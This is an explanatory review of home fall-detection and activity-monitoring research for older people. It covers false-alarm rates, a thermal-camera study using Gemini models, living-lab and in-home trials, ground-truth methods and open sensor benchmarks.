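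Two general-purpose models that interpret images and text, each with eight billion parameters, scored 0.68 on falls in the accident clips without special training. They did worse at recognising a person on the floor, scoring 0.29 and 0.31, and usually confused someone who had fallen with someone lying down. Larger models have appeared since. Junca and Junca's results with Gemini 3.8 Flash are encouraging, but they too came from staged falls.

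The accident clips are a rough substitute for footage from an older person's home. Schneider and colleagues chose clips that showed the fall clearly, and many were filmed outdoors or with a moving camera. Part of the drop therefore comes from unfamiliar scenery, which would not affect a fixed camera in a bedroom. But bedroom furniture can hide people. *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (Haque, Kosinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard joint-tracking methods missed about half of the falls in staged video where the body was partly hidden.

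A model can perform much worse on new people even when every fall is staged. Islam and colleagues built a model to predict a fall from video shortly before impact. Its F1 score was 0.89 when it was tested on actors who also appeared in the training data and 0.36 when it was tested on new actors. They describe this as a gap between simulation and reality and attribute it to the actors' preparatory movements. But they tested no real falls, so the result only shows how much the model depended on individual actors. The drop on real falls could be larger or smaller.

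### Why so few recordings exist

Besides collecting the 100,000 days of recordings, researchers have to establish that a fall happened and when. Klenk and colleagues report that others witness fewer than 20 per cent of falls, and that people who fall often misremember the details. For FARSEEING, two experts therefore independently searched each recording for the signal of the reported fall, and a panel settled their disagreements.

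Between 2012 and 2015 the project drew on more than 2,000 people and recorded 347 reported falls, of which the experts verified 208. In 77 files they could not find or confirm the fall. Other falls went unreported and are labelled in the data as ordinary activity. A detector that correctly recognises one of these falls is scored as raising a false alarm, and a model trained on the data learns to ignore such falls.

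The FARSEEING collection has hardly grown since. In 2026, Aderinola and colleagues still gave its size as 208 falls. Access is also limited, because these are patients' health data. Klenk and colleagues offered 20 selected falls on request and required a scientific board to approve any wider use. They do not share data with projects that are mainly commercial, although companies can join a research collaboration. In their 2020 review of public datasets, Casilari and colleagues counted only 22 FARSEEING falls that anyone could obtain.

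FARSEEING also contains only signals from wearable sensors, so developers cannot use it to train or test a radar, Wi-Fi or thermal detector. Canadian researchers have filmed several hundred falls in nursing homes, but only in public areas, whereas home systems often monitor bedrooms and bathrooms.

Palmerini and colleagues suggest collecting falls through smartphone apps, since many people already carry a phone with a suitable sensor. That would reduce the cost of the monitoring days, but someone would still have to ask each person what happened, preferably within a day, as FARSEEING's rules require.

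## How many false alarms does a fall detector raise in an occupied home?

Because falls at home can be months apart, most alarms will be false unless the detector makes very few mistakes. Suppose a detector caught every fall by someone who falls 2.4 times a year, the average in Fleming and Brayne's study. If it also raised one false alarm a day, about one alarm in 150 would be real. With one false alarm a month, one in six would be real.

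Accuracy, the share of judgements that are right, is a misleading measure of a fall detector because nearly every moment at home passes without a fall. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate. The number of false alarms per day is a much better guide to whether a household will keep the system switched on. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device* (2016) describes a trial in which 18 older adults used an automatic detector for up to four months. It raised 84 false alarms and recognised one real fall. Even if everyone had stayed to the end, that would average more than one false alarm per person per month. Ten left early, though not necessarily because of the alarms, so the actual rate was higher.

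Junca and Junca assume, without measuring it, that people will switch off a system that interrupts them twice a day. False alarms also burden monitoring centres. If 1,000 homes each send one false alarm a day, staff have to answer about 42 calls an hour, day and night. At one a month per home, they have about 33 calls a day.

### From a percentage to a number of alarms

Laboratory studies usually report the share of harmless movements that a program mistakes for falls. To turn that into a daily figure, multiply it by the number of judgements the program makes:

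false alarms per day = judgements per day × share of non-falls wrongly called falls

Junca and Junca's system sent an average of 9.8 clips an hour to its model over the whole recording, or 235 a day. If the model misjudged 1 per cent of them, it would raise two or three false alarms a day. A program that judges a new stretch of data every second makes 86,400 judgements a day, so the same error rate would produce 864 false alarms a day.

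In a test on real falls reported by Palmerini and colleagues, one method correctly ignored 95.5 per cent of non-falls, which would be nearly optimal in several other fields, but it raised more than five false alarms an hour. Their most promising method caught over 80 per cent of the falls and raised one false alarm every two hours, which they considered too many for practical use.

A false-alarm rate can be converted into alarms per day only if the number of judgements is known. *TaFall* (2026) describes a thermal detector trained on falls staged by volunteers in their twenties and thirties. The researchers ran it for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities, and report a false-alarm rate of 0.00126 per cent. That would mean about 22 false alarms a day if the program judged the scene 20 times a second, the speed at which it processes images, or about one a day if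 it judged once a second. Both numbers would be lower after allowing for moments when nobody was in view, which the program ignores.

Broadley and colleagues explain that percentages from different homes are hard to compare because the number of non-falls in a day depends on how someone divides the day up. In a laboratory, researchers can count ten non-falls when a volunteer sits down ten times. For homes, one study in the Broadley review assumed 30 fall-like events a day. Counting alarms per day avoids the problem but requires continuous recording, which new studies often lack. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection*, published in October 2026, reports two false alarms in 80 scripted everyday movements, both when a volunteer lay down quickly. The researchers did not estimate an hourly rate because separate scripted movements do not add up to a period of monitoring.

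### One room for eight days

Junca and Junca recorded continuously in a bedroom with a desk, where people worked, talked, rested and walked past. They used a microphone and a thermal camera that produced about nine images a second, each 160 by 120 pixels. The camera worked for 98.2 hours between 6 and 13 September 2026. The researchers excluded the hours in which they had staged falls or tested the system's response, which left 76 hours of ordinary life.

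The rule that selects clips for the model triggered 3,769 times, or 38 times an hour. Most of these triggers came during an event already in progress, so the system merged them. Each clip normally ran from three seconds before the trigger to 15 seconds after it. The 76 ordinary hours produced 395 clips, and Gemini 3.8 Flash checked each one for an upright person collapsing onto the floor. At about 0.9 US cents a clip, checking a month of ordinary life would cost roughly $34.

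For comparison, the researchers cut 438 staged falls and 563 clips without a fall from the public laboratory recordings, which were made with a coarser thermal sensor (32 by 24 pixels). They also built two conventional programs. One is a rule that reports a fall when the top of the warm shape drops quickly and stays low. The other is a classifier trained on 23 measurements of the warm shape, such as its height and width, from recordings of four of the six performers. The researchers tested all the programs on recordings of the other two performers and on the home recordings.

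| Program | Laboratory falls caught | Laboratory non-falls called falls | Visible home falls caught | Ordinary home clips called falls | False alarms per day at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 100% | 1.1% | 6 of 9 | 45 of 395 | 14.2 |
| Hand-written rule | 94% | 1.1% | 7 of 9 | 76 of 395 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 0% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 395 | 0 |

The classifier was wrong about 1.1 per cent of clips in the laboratory. A day of ordinary life at home produced 125 clips, so at that rate it would have raised about 1.4 false alarms a day. It raised ten times as many, because it was wrong about 11 per cent of the home clips. The laboratory clips without a fall showed people walking, sitting or getting up from the floor, a small part of what happens in a bedroom. A laboratory error rate can therefore be far too low for home use, even when it is correctly converted into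 alarms per day.

Gemini's weakness was missed falls, and its explanations suggest that this was partly because the falls were staged. Across all six performers, it missed 135 laboratory falls, and its output described 87 of them as controlled movements such as crouching or sitting down. Like the actors in staged videos, the performers got up within seconds. Gemini detected 77 per cent of the falls when the person was still on the floor at the end of the clip, compared with 62 per cent when the person was already up.

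These laboratory figures leave out falls from bed. The model missed all 24 of them, and in the same recordings it wrongly reported 12 falls when a performer lay down on the bed. With so few pixels, a body on the bed looks much like a body on the floor below it. A system for frail people would have to tell the two apart, because getting out of bed at night is an obvious time to fall.

The model also reported none of the 22 home clips that began after a staged fall, with the person already on the floor, because the prompt covered only collapses. Some of these clips came from a simulated wait for help of about 20 minutes. If the model misses a fall, it will therefore also fail to report the person lying there afterward. Junca and Junca recommend asking the model a separate question about whether someone is on the floor now and for how long.

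### A sentence written for another camera position

Gemini missed five of the nine visible home falls because its prompt said that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. That instruction was written for recordings made from 8 September, when the camera stood low behind the bed and could not see the floor. With an earlier prompt, the model inferred most of the falls staged there from a sudden drop and a thud, but it also called deliberate lie-downs falls. The instruction stopped both the correct inferences and the false alarms. The nine visible falls, however, date from 6 September, when the camera could see most of the floor. Several people ended up lying along the edge of the picture, and the model treated them as out of view. In some answers it described a collapse but did not call it a fall because of the instruction.

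Nine falls is a small sample. If removing the sentence had no effect, five changes would still all go in the same direction about once in 16 tries. The laboratory results make chance an unlikely explanation, because removing the sentence there raised the share of 140 falls caught from 69 to 83 per cent, with no false alarms in 182 clips without a fall.

Removing the sentence also made the model call both deliberate lie-downs falls, so an older person who exercises on the floor would probably set it off. It is also unclear whether the shorter prompt raises as few false alarms in ordinary life. The researchers tested it on only 73 of the 395 ordinary clips, a sample equivalent to about 14 hours. It raised no false alarms, but a test that short cannot rule out six a day.

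Junca and Junca propose taking such rules out of the prompt. The model would report what it observed, such as where the person ended up and whether the landing was visible, and ordinary code would then apply a rule suited to that camera's position. An installer who moved the camera would change a setting instead of rewriting the prompt, which the model might misinterpret.

### Updates that nobody in the home can see

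The same prompt also gave different results with different versions of the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 86 per cent of the laboratory falls by the two performers kept for testing, Gemini 3.7 Flash 80 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 69 per cent. None raised a false alarm on the corresponding clips without a fall. Each newer version was less likely to label a clip as a fall, although newer versions are generally more capable.

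A service that moved from version 3.5 to 3.8 would have missed nearly one staged fall in three, up from about one in seven, with the same cameras, homes and prompt. Families would be unlikely to notice, because the system would still raise no false alarms. A supplier can keep using one version for as long as Google offers it, and repeat its tests on recorded falls before each change of version.

Even an unchanged version can give different answers to the same clip. When the researchers sent the same 1,001 laboratory clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash twice, its verdict changed on 41, almost all of them falls. This suggests asking twice and raising the alarm if either answer is yes. In the laboratory, that raised the share of falls caught from 67 to 72 per cent across all six performers, without adding a false alarm.

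A hosted model's response time can also change without warning. The home clips, which were longer than the laboratory ones and had sound, typically took 21 seconds to judge, and one in ten took over 74 seconds. Since each clip runs for 15 seconds after the trigger, the resident would usually hear "Are you okay?" more than half a minute after falling. When the service slowed down or failed to reply, the researchers repeated their requests until every clip had an answer. That is the right way to study the model's judgement, but the results therefore assume that the service always replies eventually. A live system that gave up after a minute would have missed some falls that are listed as caught in the table. It would also have raised no false alarms while the service was down, so an outage would look the same as a period without alarms unless the system recorded its unanswered requests.

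### What 76 quiet hours can prove

No false alarms in 76 hours does not mean that the true rate is zero. If false alarms occur at random, at an average of λ a day, then

probability of no false alarms in T days = e^(−λT)

The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the false alarm rate at which a test lasting T days would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of recording none. Solving for that rate gives λ = 3.69 ÷ T. Junca and Junca's 76 hours are 3.17 days, so the limit is 3.69 ÷ 3.17, or about 1.2 false alarms a day. Their result is compatible with any rate from zero to about eight false alarms a week.

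Showing that the rate is below one a month takes about 111 days (3.69 × 30) of testing without a false alarm. If one occurs, the multiplier rises to 5.57, and the test has to last 167 days.

*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* shows that a short test can mislead. Five young adults wore the sensors for 28.6 hours in all, and the program raised no false alarms. Nine care-home residents then wore them for 214 hours, and it raised ten, or 1.1 a day. Older people may move differently, but chance could also explain the difference, because at 1.1 false alarms a day, a 28.6-hour test would have none about a quarter of the time.

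Ten homes could supply the 111 days in less than two weeks, but the result would be an average over homes and people that can differ widely. *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* tested a phone-based detector on three people at home for two to seven days each. At a setting that caught 90 per cent of falls, the detector raised 1.0, 4.6 and 1.1 false alarms a day for the three. A simpler method that used a fixed threshold raised fewer than five a day for two of them and 357 a day for the third.

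Junca and Junca's figure also depends on which hours they counted. They excluded one afternoon because, by their own account, they had been testing the system, and they disclose that they decided this after the model had reported a fall that afternoon. Someone had dropped behind the bed and come back on all fours. If the afternoon counted as ordinary life, there would be one false alarm in 80 hours and an upper limit of about 1.7 a day.

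The room was also mostly empty, with a warm body in view in only 10 per cent of the recorded images. If the ordinary hours were similar, somebody was in view for about eight hours in all. For an older woman who spends ten hours a day in front of the camera, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about five false alarms a day. None of the ambient-sensor studies that Broadley and colleagues reviewed reported how much of the time a resident was within range.

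The falls were all staged by people much younger than those the system is for, and the home was a single room used by the two researchers. Both are founders of Senecta, which is developing the system and paid for the study. They have published the laboratory clips with the model's answers, so others can check those results. The home recordings contain private conversations and have not been published, so nobody outside the company can check the report of no false alarms.

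### Trials that lasted months

Longer trials with real residents give more reliable figures, and most are worse. In *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (2015), 16 older people wore an accelerometer for a total of 15,500 hours. It caught 12 of their 15 falls and raised 0.049 false alarms per hour, or 1.2 in 24 hours of wear. That rate implies about 760 false alarms over the trial, or more than 60 for every fall caught. A small change to the analysis halved the rate.

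*Radar placement for fall detection* reports a 336-day trial in the apartment of a 76-year-old woman who fell 11 times in her living room. She had a cat, whose jumps also registered on the radar. When set to catch all 11 falls, a single ceiling radar raised 83.7 false alarms a day. Adding a wall radar reduced this to 8.6, because one radar measures movement up and down and the other measures movement across the room. Allowing the system to miss the weakest fall, which happened at the edge of both radars' range, lowered the rate to 2.4 a day.

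The same paper corrects an earlier, much better result from a ten-day test, in which a ceiling radar caught every fall with 1.6 false alarms a day. The researchers had removed the periods when staff or visitors were present, and with those periods included, the rate was 58.3 a day. The system is meant to protect people who are alone, so removing those periods had seemed reasonable, but in practice it has no easy way to know when someone is alone.

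Video-based detectors did worst. Debard, Mertens and colleagues installed cameras in the homes of seven older people in Belgium and stored over 21,000 hours of video (*Camera-based fall detection using real-world versus simulated data*, 2015). Their program caught 88 per cent of staged falls and correctly dismissed 95.6 per cent of other events. They then tested it on 21 real falls, each with the 24 hours of video leading up to it. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 13 of the falls and raised 3,753 false alarms, or 179 a day. A stricter setting cut false alarms to about six a day but caught only four falls.

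Many of these errors occurred because ordinary activities last longer than staged clips. The program found people by comparing each image with a stored picture of the empty room, which it kept updating. A woman who sat still for hours gradually became part of the stored picture, and when she stood up, the program mistook the chair she had left for a second person. Visitors caused 16 per cent of the false alarms the researchers examined, objects about the size of a person caused 18 per cent, and changes in the light caused 5 per cent.

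*TaFall* reports similar unexpected errors from a thermal camera system during 27 days in care facilities. The program misidentified a warm patch on a bed as a body after someone had walked out of view. A backpack hid the heat of one person's torso, so the program identified the legs as a whole person who had suddenly become much shorter. Hot objects also caused errors, though staff could remove some of them.

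Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, have the best record. *Testing non-wearable fall detection methods in the homes of older adults* (2016) reports a two-year comparison of radar, webcams and depth cameras in ten apartments, after which the researchers chose depth cameras for another 94. In an earlier trial, Stone and Skubic collected a combined nine years of depth recordings in 13 apartments. According to *Evaluation of Kinect 3D Sensor for Healthcare Imaging*, their system caught 98 per cent of falls with one false alarm a month. That is about 108 false alarms over the nine years, enough to estimate the rate well.

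The 98 per cent detection rate is less reliable because stunt actors performed 445 of the 454 recorded falls, and residents had only nine. A program could miss all nine and still score 98 per cent. The false-alarm rate may not hold in busier rooms. The Center for Health Design (2015) summarises a pilot with depth cameras in six hospital rooms, which found about 11 false alarms a month in 100 weeks of data.

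| System | Length of test | Falls caught | False alarms per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one room | 76 hours | 4 of 9 staged | 0 (upper limit 1.2) | Junca and Junca |
| Wearable, 16 people | 15,500 hours | 12 of 15 real | 1.2, later 0.6, if worn all day | *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* |
| One radar, one apartment | 336 days | 11 of 11 real | 83.7 | *Radar placement for fall detection* |
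| Two radars, same apartment | 336 days | 11 of 11 real | 8.6 | *Radar placement for fall detection* |
| Video, five homes | 504 hours | 13 of 21 real | 179 | Debard and colleagues |
| Depth camera, 13 apartments | Nine years in all | 98%, nearly all staged | About 0.03 | *Evaluation of Kinect 3D Sensor for Healthcare Imaging* |

Results from a short test can also omit false alarms. Liu, Popescu and colleagues (2016) report that a radar system in a senior living facility detected all six falls in one apartment in a week. That is encouraging, but the system in the year-long radar trial also detected every fall while raising 83.7 false alarms a day, so a detection rate is of little use without the false alarm rate.

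Most of these alarms never reached anyone. In their 2018 review, Broadley and colleagues found no study in which ambient sensors alone had raised live alarms. The radar and video programs ran on stored recordings, so the woman with the cat never received the 8.6 false alarms a day that the better system would have sent.

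## What can a living lab show before a system goes into homes?

Developers often try a system first in a living lab, such as a furnished test flat, because each fault in an occupied home can require a visit, and somebody may be relying on the system when it fails. According to the review *Communities of Practice and Living Labs*, researchers also use the term "living lab" for projects in participants' own homes, in care homes and in hospitals, so a "living lab" study may have taken place in real homes.

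### Four stages of testing

| Stage | Usual participants | Failures it can reveal | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Healthy volunteers following a script | Sensors that cannot register an activity; software crashes | The script, cameras, reference instruments |
| Living lab | Volunteers, for an hour to a few days | Overloaded networks, blind spots, confusion between overlapping activities | Cameras in shared rooms, location tags |
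| Volunteers' homes | People comfortable with technology, for weeks or months | Poor broadband, awkward layouts, flat batteries | Diaries, questionnaires, short filmed sessions |
| Intended users' homes | Frail people, people with dementia and their carers | Tampering, alerts that nobody answers, upkeep that a service cannot afford | Phone calls, carers' reports |

Faults are easiest to trace in the early stages of testing because less is going on. Contreras, Saied and colleagues, in *Integrated technologies of care*, had seven people follow a scripted routine in a home-like laboratory in Edinburgh, one person and one activity at a time. For the test of a breathing sensor, participants breathed in time with a metronome. If a reading disagreed with the script, the sensor or its software was probably at fault. However, the test did not cover visitors or people doing two things at once, such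 as boiling a kettle while getting dressed.

The same group has since put some of its sensors in older people's homes for short periods. *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (Contreras, Smola and colleagues, 2025) combines the sensor data from these homes with interviews, floor plans and observations of how each person lives, because in a home there is no script to define what is normal.

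Skipping a stage of testing can make the results hard to interpret. In *Sensor-based assessment of Katz-defined care needs to support ageing in place*, Al Omari, Jansen and colleagues describe SANDRA, a Belgian project that uses sensors to judge how much help someone needs with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. After bench tests, the team asked healthy adults to complete a full routine in a simulation apartment. The sensors worked steadily, but participants did several tasks close together, and the team could not always tell the tasks apart in the sensor record. The team now recommends an extra stage in which people perform each activity on its own.

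### One vibration sensor, a test flat and two homes

*Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring*, published in January 2026, describes one system's move from a living lab into the homes of two women with dementia who lived alone. The system's sensors plug into wall sockets and detect vibrations in floors and counters from footsteps, running water or a pill bottle. Each home had four or five sensors per hub.

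The living lab was a one-bedroom test flat with cameras and microphones. Over seven days, four healthy young adults walked between rooms, brushed their teeth and took pills from a bottle. Each sensor takes about 7,000 readings a second, producing roughly 16 gigabytes a day. Sending all of it directly to the hub overloaded the network and corrupted data. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether a sensor was working. They simplified the way the sensors send data, added check data that lets the hub repair damaged messages, and set up a secure link for status reports. A living lab is a good place to find such faults because they don't depend on who lives there.

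One fault remained after testing in the flat. The rate at which the sensors took readings fluctuated about as much in the first woman's home as it had in the flat, and steadied only after a further change for the second home.

Testing in the flat could not have revealed what the first woman would do with the sensors, because the young volunteers there knew what the devices were and had no reason to unplug them. She was 84, and she and her family used sticky notes to help her memory, so the researchers left a reminder beside each sensor. By the end of the week, she had tampered with every sensor. When the researchers interviewed her, she could not remember removing anything.

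The second woman, who was 88, had two sets of five sensors for a week. Her son chose the positions for one set, and a large language model chose them for the other, using the researchers' description of the sensors, rooms and furniture. The model asked a family member about topics such as privacy and memory loss, then listed possible positions. It scored each one for signal quality and the resident's likely reaction, and recommended the position with the highest total.

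| Home | Who chose the positions | Sensors untouched after a week | Signal strength | Labelled video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84-year-old | Researchers, for the best signal | None | Strongest | None |
| 88-year-old | Her son | 5 of 5 | Weakest | 30 minutes, for both sets |
| 88-year-old | Language model | 4 of 5 | In between | 30 minutes, for both sets |

The results suggest a trade-off, since a spot that gives a clear signal may also be one where the resident notices the device. But the difference in tampering between the son's positions and the model's is a single sensor, which stood in plain sight on a counter. If each sensor had a one-in-five chance of being tampered with, a set of five would have no tampering about a third of the time, so this difference could be random. The difference between the two homes is larger, but it could be due to the women as much as to the positions.

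The project did not measure how well the system recognised activities in either home. In the test flat, the researchers plotted 284 labelled examples of four activities, and these formed separate groups, which suggests that a model could tell them apart. They had no labels from the first woman's home. In the second, they filmed for 30 minutes at the end of the week while the woman demonstrated everyday activities at their request. The son's positions gave the weakest signal, and without labels nobody can know whether it was still strong enough to recognise her taking her pills.

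The number of labelled events needed is easy to estimate. If a system recognises a share p of n events, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a monitor detects 80 per cent of the times a person takes pills. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 61 labelled events, or a month of labels for someone who takes pills twice a day. A fully labelled week would give 14 events and a margin of error of 21 points. Half an hour of demonstrations might include only one or two events.

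### Four living labs

| Living lab | Dwelling and sensors | Residents | Length of stay | Reliability figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMUS, Grenoble | 60 square metres; 23 motion, contact and plug sensors | 18 volunteers, two to four at a time | 21 sessions of about an hour | None |
| NeuroTec Loft, Bern | 3.5 rooms; three laser scanners | Three people with multiple sclerosis, each alone | 6.5 to 9 hours | Amount of usable data |
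| Age-SenseAI, Ancona | Four areas with movable walls; motion, door, bed, camera and wearable sensors | Two people, to demonstrate the location tags | No stays yet | None |
| SPHERE house, Bristol | Two-bedroom terraced house; motion, appliance, water and wearable sensors, cameras | 12 pairs, one person in each with Parkinson's disease | Five days and four nights | Extra technical visits |

In *MuRAL*, Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2025) recorded volunteers in Grenoble, giving them roles such as spouses or flatmates and letting them do as they liked. The volunteers cooked and ate real meals but only pretended to shower or use the toilet. Six ceiling cameras filmed the shared rooms, and one person used the video to label who had set off each signal. The researchers then deleted the footage. They used the labelled signals to test a language model, GPT-4o, which matched about 70 per cent of signals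 to the right person but identified only 42 per cent of activities correctly.

The flat had no pressure sensors, so Chen and colleagues put contact sensors on the toilet lid and between the dining table and its chairs. They asked the volunteers to close the lid and push the chairs back in after each use. In an ordinary home, someone would forget to push a chair in, and the record would show a person at the table until the next meal.

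In *Feasibility of Privacy-Preserving LiDAR-Based Continuous Gait and Activity Monitoring* (2026), Single, Mollà-Casanova and colleagues used laser scanners at shin height to measure how three people walked over a day in a flat in Bern, while staff watched over them remotely. The scanners produced usable data for all three, but the software did not count the walks it rejected, so the share it tracked successfully is unknown. One participant appeared to walk 68 per cent more slowly after 1 p.m., but that figure rests on few steps, and no second instrument measured their walking to check it. An earlier description of the flat, *An Instrumented Apartment to Monitor Human Behavior*, lists cameras and a reference medical device for each type of sensor, so the flat could have provided a second instrument. A living lab provides ground truth only when researchers run the reference equipment alongside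 the system they are testing.

In *Living Lab Assessment for the Development of a Non-Invasive Sensor Network*, Casaccia, Meletani and colleagues chose location tags as ground truth for the Ancona lab. Residents wear the tags, and five fixed receivers locate them to within about 30 centimetres. The tags can show which of two people went to the kitchen, but not whether that person cooked.

The Bristol stays were the longest, and the evidence from them dates from 2020 and 2021. Morgan, Tonkin and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease*, report that a researcher normally visited once during each stay, but two pairs had a second visit for technical reasons. Two extra visits in 60 days would be about 12 a year, three times the rate in the retirement flats that Choi and colleagues studied. Two visits are too few for a reliable estimate,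 but they show that a carefully prepared house can also need repairs.

### Control, safety and realism

The main argument for a living lab is that researchers can see what happens and arrange for particular things to happen. They can also take risks that would be harder to manage in private homes. The plan for the Bristol study, *Protocol for PD SENSORS*, called for participants with Parkinson's disease to stop their medication for more than 12 hours so that the sensors could record their untreated symptoms. Preparing for that risk is easier in one house than in 12.

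Critics doubt that people behave in a test dwelling as they do at home. Siakopoulou, Billis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Living Labs Through Real-World Experimentation*, tested this by measuring the indoor walking speed of older adults in a living lab and in real homes. People walked more slowly at home, and their speed varied more. A system that used a speed threshold set in the living lab could therefore report a decline in someone who was walking at her usual speed. The study covered only three people, too few to show how large the difference usually is.

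Part of the difference may come from participants knowing about the sensors. Some Bristol participants said they had changed their behaviour during the stay. Longer monitoring may not remove this effect. *Renegotiating autonomy and safety*, a study in a Chinese housing complex for older people, followed residents over time because the effects of living with monitoring emerge gradually.

Short stays also reveal little about how often hardware fails. Suppose a sensor fails on average once in two years. The 23 sensors in Grenoble ran for about 21 hours of sessions, or 20 sensor-days in total, so the chance that at least one would fail was about 3 per cent. Observing ten failures would take 7,300 sensor-days, or 20 sensors for a year. A living lab could do this by leaving its sensors on between visitors, and could publish the fault log, though batteries would last longer in an often-empty flat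 than in an occupied home.

Some problems take years to appear. *Off-the-Shelf AAL* (2026) reports on sensors that have been in one Austrian woman's house for over ten years. She lives alone in a village and was 87 in 2025. The researchers replaced her hub with a different model in 2017, around 2020 and in 2023, once because the maker and its user community were losing interest in the old one. A supplier that installs a system for ten years should budget for several hubs.

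Living labs also tend to attract people unlike the eventual users. Chen and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists. In the University of Twente's *IMPROve new technologies for healthy ageing*, people over 65 visit a research home on campus once, which rules out anyone too frail to travel. Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues consulted 112 people aged 50 and over, 78 per cent of whom had a college education, before collecting data in a model home (*Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, 2025).

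Home trials can select people just as strictly. Fritz excluded people with dementia and some pet owners. A randomised trial in Australia, *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, excluded anyone unwilling to leave the electricity on overnight. That is reasonable for a trial, but a service would have such people among its users, and their hubs would lose power every night.

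An easier objection to answer is that, in a living lab, the people who built the system usually install it and are nearby when it breaks. *Adoption and Use of a Smart Home Connected Care System* describes a British trial in which a telecommunications company offered its 393 participants only remote help with installation. A living lab could imitate this by giving a volunteer the boxed system and a helpline number and keeping the engineers away.

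A living lab also has one floor plan, and models often lose accuracy in a different one. The movable walls in Ancona let researchers repeat a test in several layouts, but the building materials that affect radio signals would stay the same. The Grenoble team placed its sensors so that their ranges did not overlap, which may not be possible in a small flat.

### Ground truth without cameras everywhere

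Few people would accept cameras in every room for months, so researchers in occupied homes combine partial records.

Data on scripted activities is the quickest to collect. In the vibration project, the researchers asked each resident to perform a list of activities on the day of installation and checked that the sensors detected them. Repeating the list every month would show whether a sensor had moved or weakened. A script should also include actions that participants skip. *Towards Wearable Opportunistic Crowdsensing for Open-Vocabulary Activity Data Collection* (2026) describes a laboratory test of a wearable labelling tool in which an experimenter told participants at random to carry out or skip each scheduled action, so the researchers could count false detections as well as missed ones. But *DISCOVER* (2025), a paper on labelling smart-home data, argues that people following a schedule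 do not behave naturally.

Diaries cover natural behaviour but rely on memory and effort. Even records made on the spot can be too coarse. The SANDRA participants logged their own activities using a clock in each room, and tasks ran together in those logs. Diaries work better for events that are rare and easy to remember. *Differences in Life Space Activity Patterns Between Older Adults* used a weekly questionnaire that asked only whether anyone had stayed overnight and whether the participant had spent a night away. The answers can explain an empty bed or a sudden rise in kitchen activity.

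Short filmed sessions show exactly when things happen. In Bristol, Morgan and colleagues filmed the shared rooms for one to three agreed hours a day, up to 15 hours per stay, and all 24 participants found limited filming acceptable. This filming leaves out bathrooms and bedrooms, where many falls happen. Filming can also disturb the sensors. Researchers who study vibration sensing warn that an observer who walks around or gives loud instructions produces vibrations too.

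Asking residents by phone to confirm what a monitor has detected takes the least equipment. Wang, Saragadam and colleagues, in *Unsupervised, Personalized, and Interpretable Activity Recognition and Anomaly Detection*, monitored one person's flat for over 90 days, and the resident confirmed unusual events the program had flagged, such as bathroom visits of more than an hour without a shower. Replies become scarce with more people. Fritz's system raised 4,719 alerts, and participants answered 442 of the emails and text messages about them, or 9 per cent. Health workers and nurses followed up most of the rest. Weekend alerts went out at nine on Monday morning, when a participant might no longer remember Saturday's breakfast.

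Calling only after an alert also cannot reveal the events that a system missed, so staff need to call on some days without an alert too. Suppose a system runs for 1,000 days and raises an alert on 50 of them, and calls confirm that 30 alerts were real. Staff also phone on 95 of the 950 days without an alert, chosen at random, and learn that an event had occurred on two of them. Because they called on a tenth of those days, the system probably missed about 20 events in total. It therefore caught about 30 of 50, a sensitivity of 60 per cent. With only two missed events found, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent, so a service would need many more calls to narrow the range.

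All these methods except filming depend on the resident's cooperation, and diaries and phone calls also depend on her memory. The 84-year-old in the vibration project could not remember unplugging the sensors a few days earlier, so she could not have confirmed a fall or a missed meal either. The researchers suggest that a smart speaker could ask residents what they are doing as they do it, but they have not tested this with people who have dementia yet. Until someone does, the most practical check is a carer who visits often and writes down what she finds.

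## What do open benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Few teams can pay for months of recording in occupied homes with somebody on hand to confirm what happened, so many test their programs on recordings that other researchers have published. An open benchmark is a public recording with a fixed task, such as recognising cooking and sleeping from motion sensors, and a fixed way of scoring it. Teams can compare their programs on identical data, but the score covers only the homes and people in the recording. The researchers who made the recording have also already installed the sensors, kept them running and usually tidied the data, so the score doesn't test that work.

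### The main open recordings

| Recording | Homes and people | Length | Labels | Gaps and faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASAS | 189 community homes | Collected from 2007 to 2024 | Daily activities, in the homes that developers use most | Left in, not marked |
| Amsterdam homes | A few homes with one resident each | Two to four weeks each | Daily activities | Not marked |
| TIHM | 56 homes of people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment | 50 days each on average | Six kinds of health alert | Mostly left in |
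| CSI-Bench | 26 homes and other indoor places, 35 people aged 23 to 42 | 461 hours in all | Falls, breathing, position, activity and others | Removed |

CASAS, a project at Washington State University, has by far the most homes with motion and door sensors, with a total of 189 according to *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection* (Mou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Developers of activity-recognition programs tend to use the same few homes, especially Aruba and Milan. *CARE* (2025), which presents one such program, uses Milan, with 35 sensors and 4,060 labelled activities, and two smaller recordings with 842 and 634 activities. Fiori and colleagues deliberately used only two CASAS homes, because using more could have fitted their model too closely to the way CASAS equips a home. Another CASAS recording has 26 pairs of people but only one floor plan, according to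 *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning*.

Fiori and colleagues count the recordings that van Kasteren's group made in Amsterdam homes among the earliest and most influential benchmarks. The recordings last only a few weeks, which can be enough to show when someone usually makes breakfast but rarely enough to include a sensor's battery running out.

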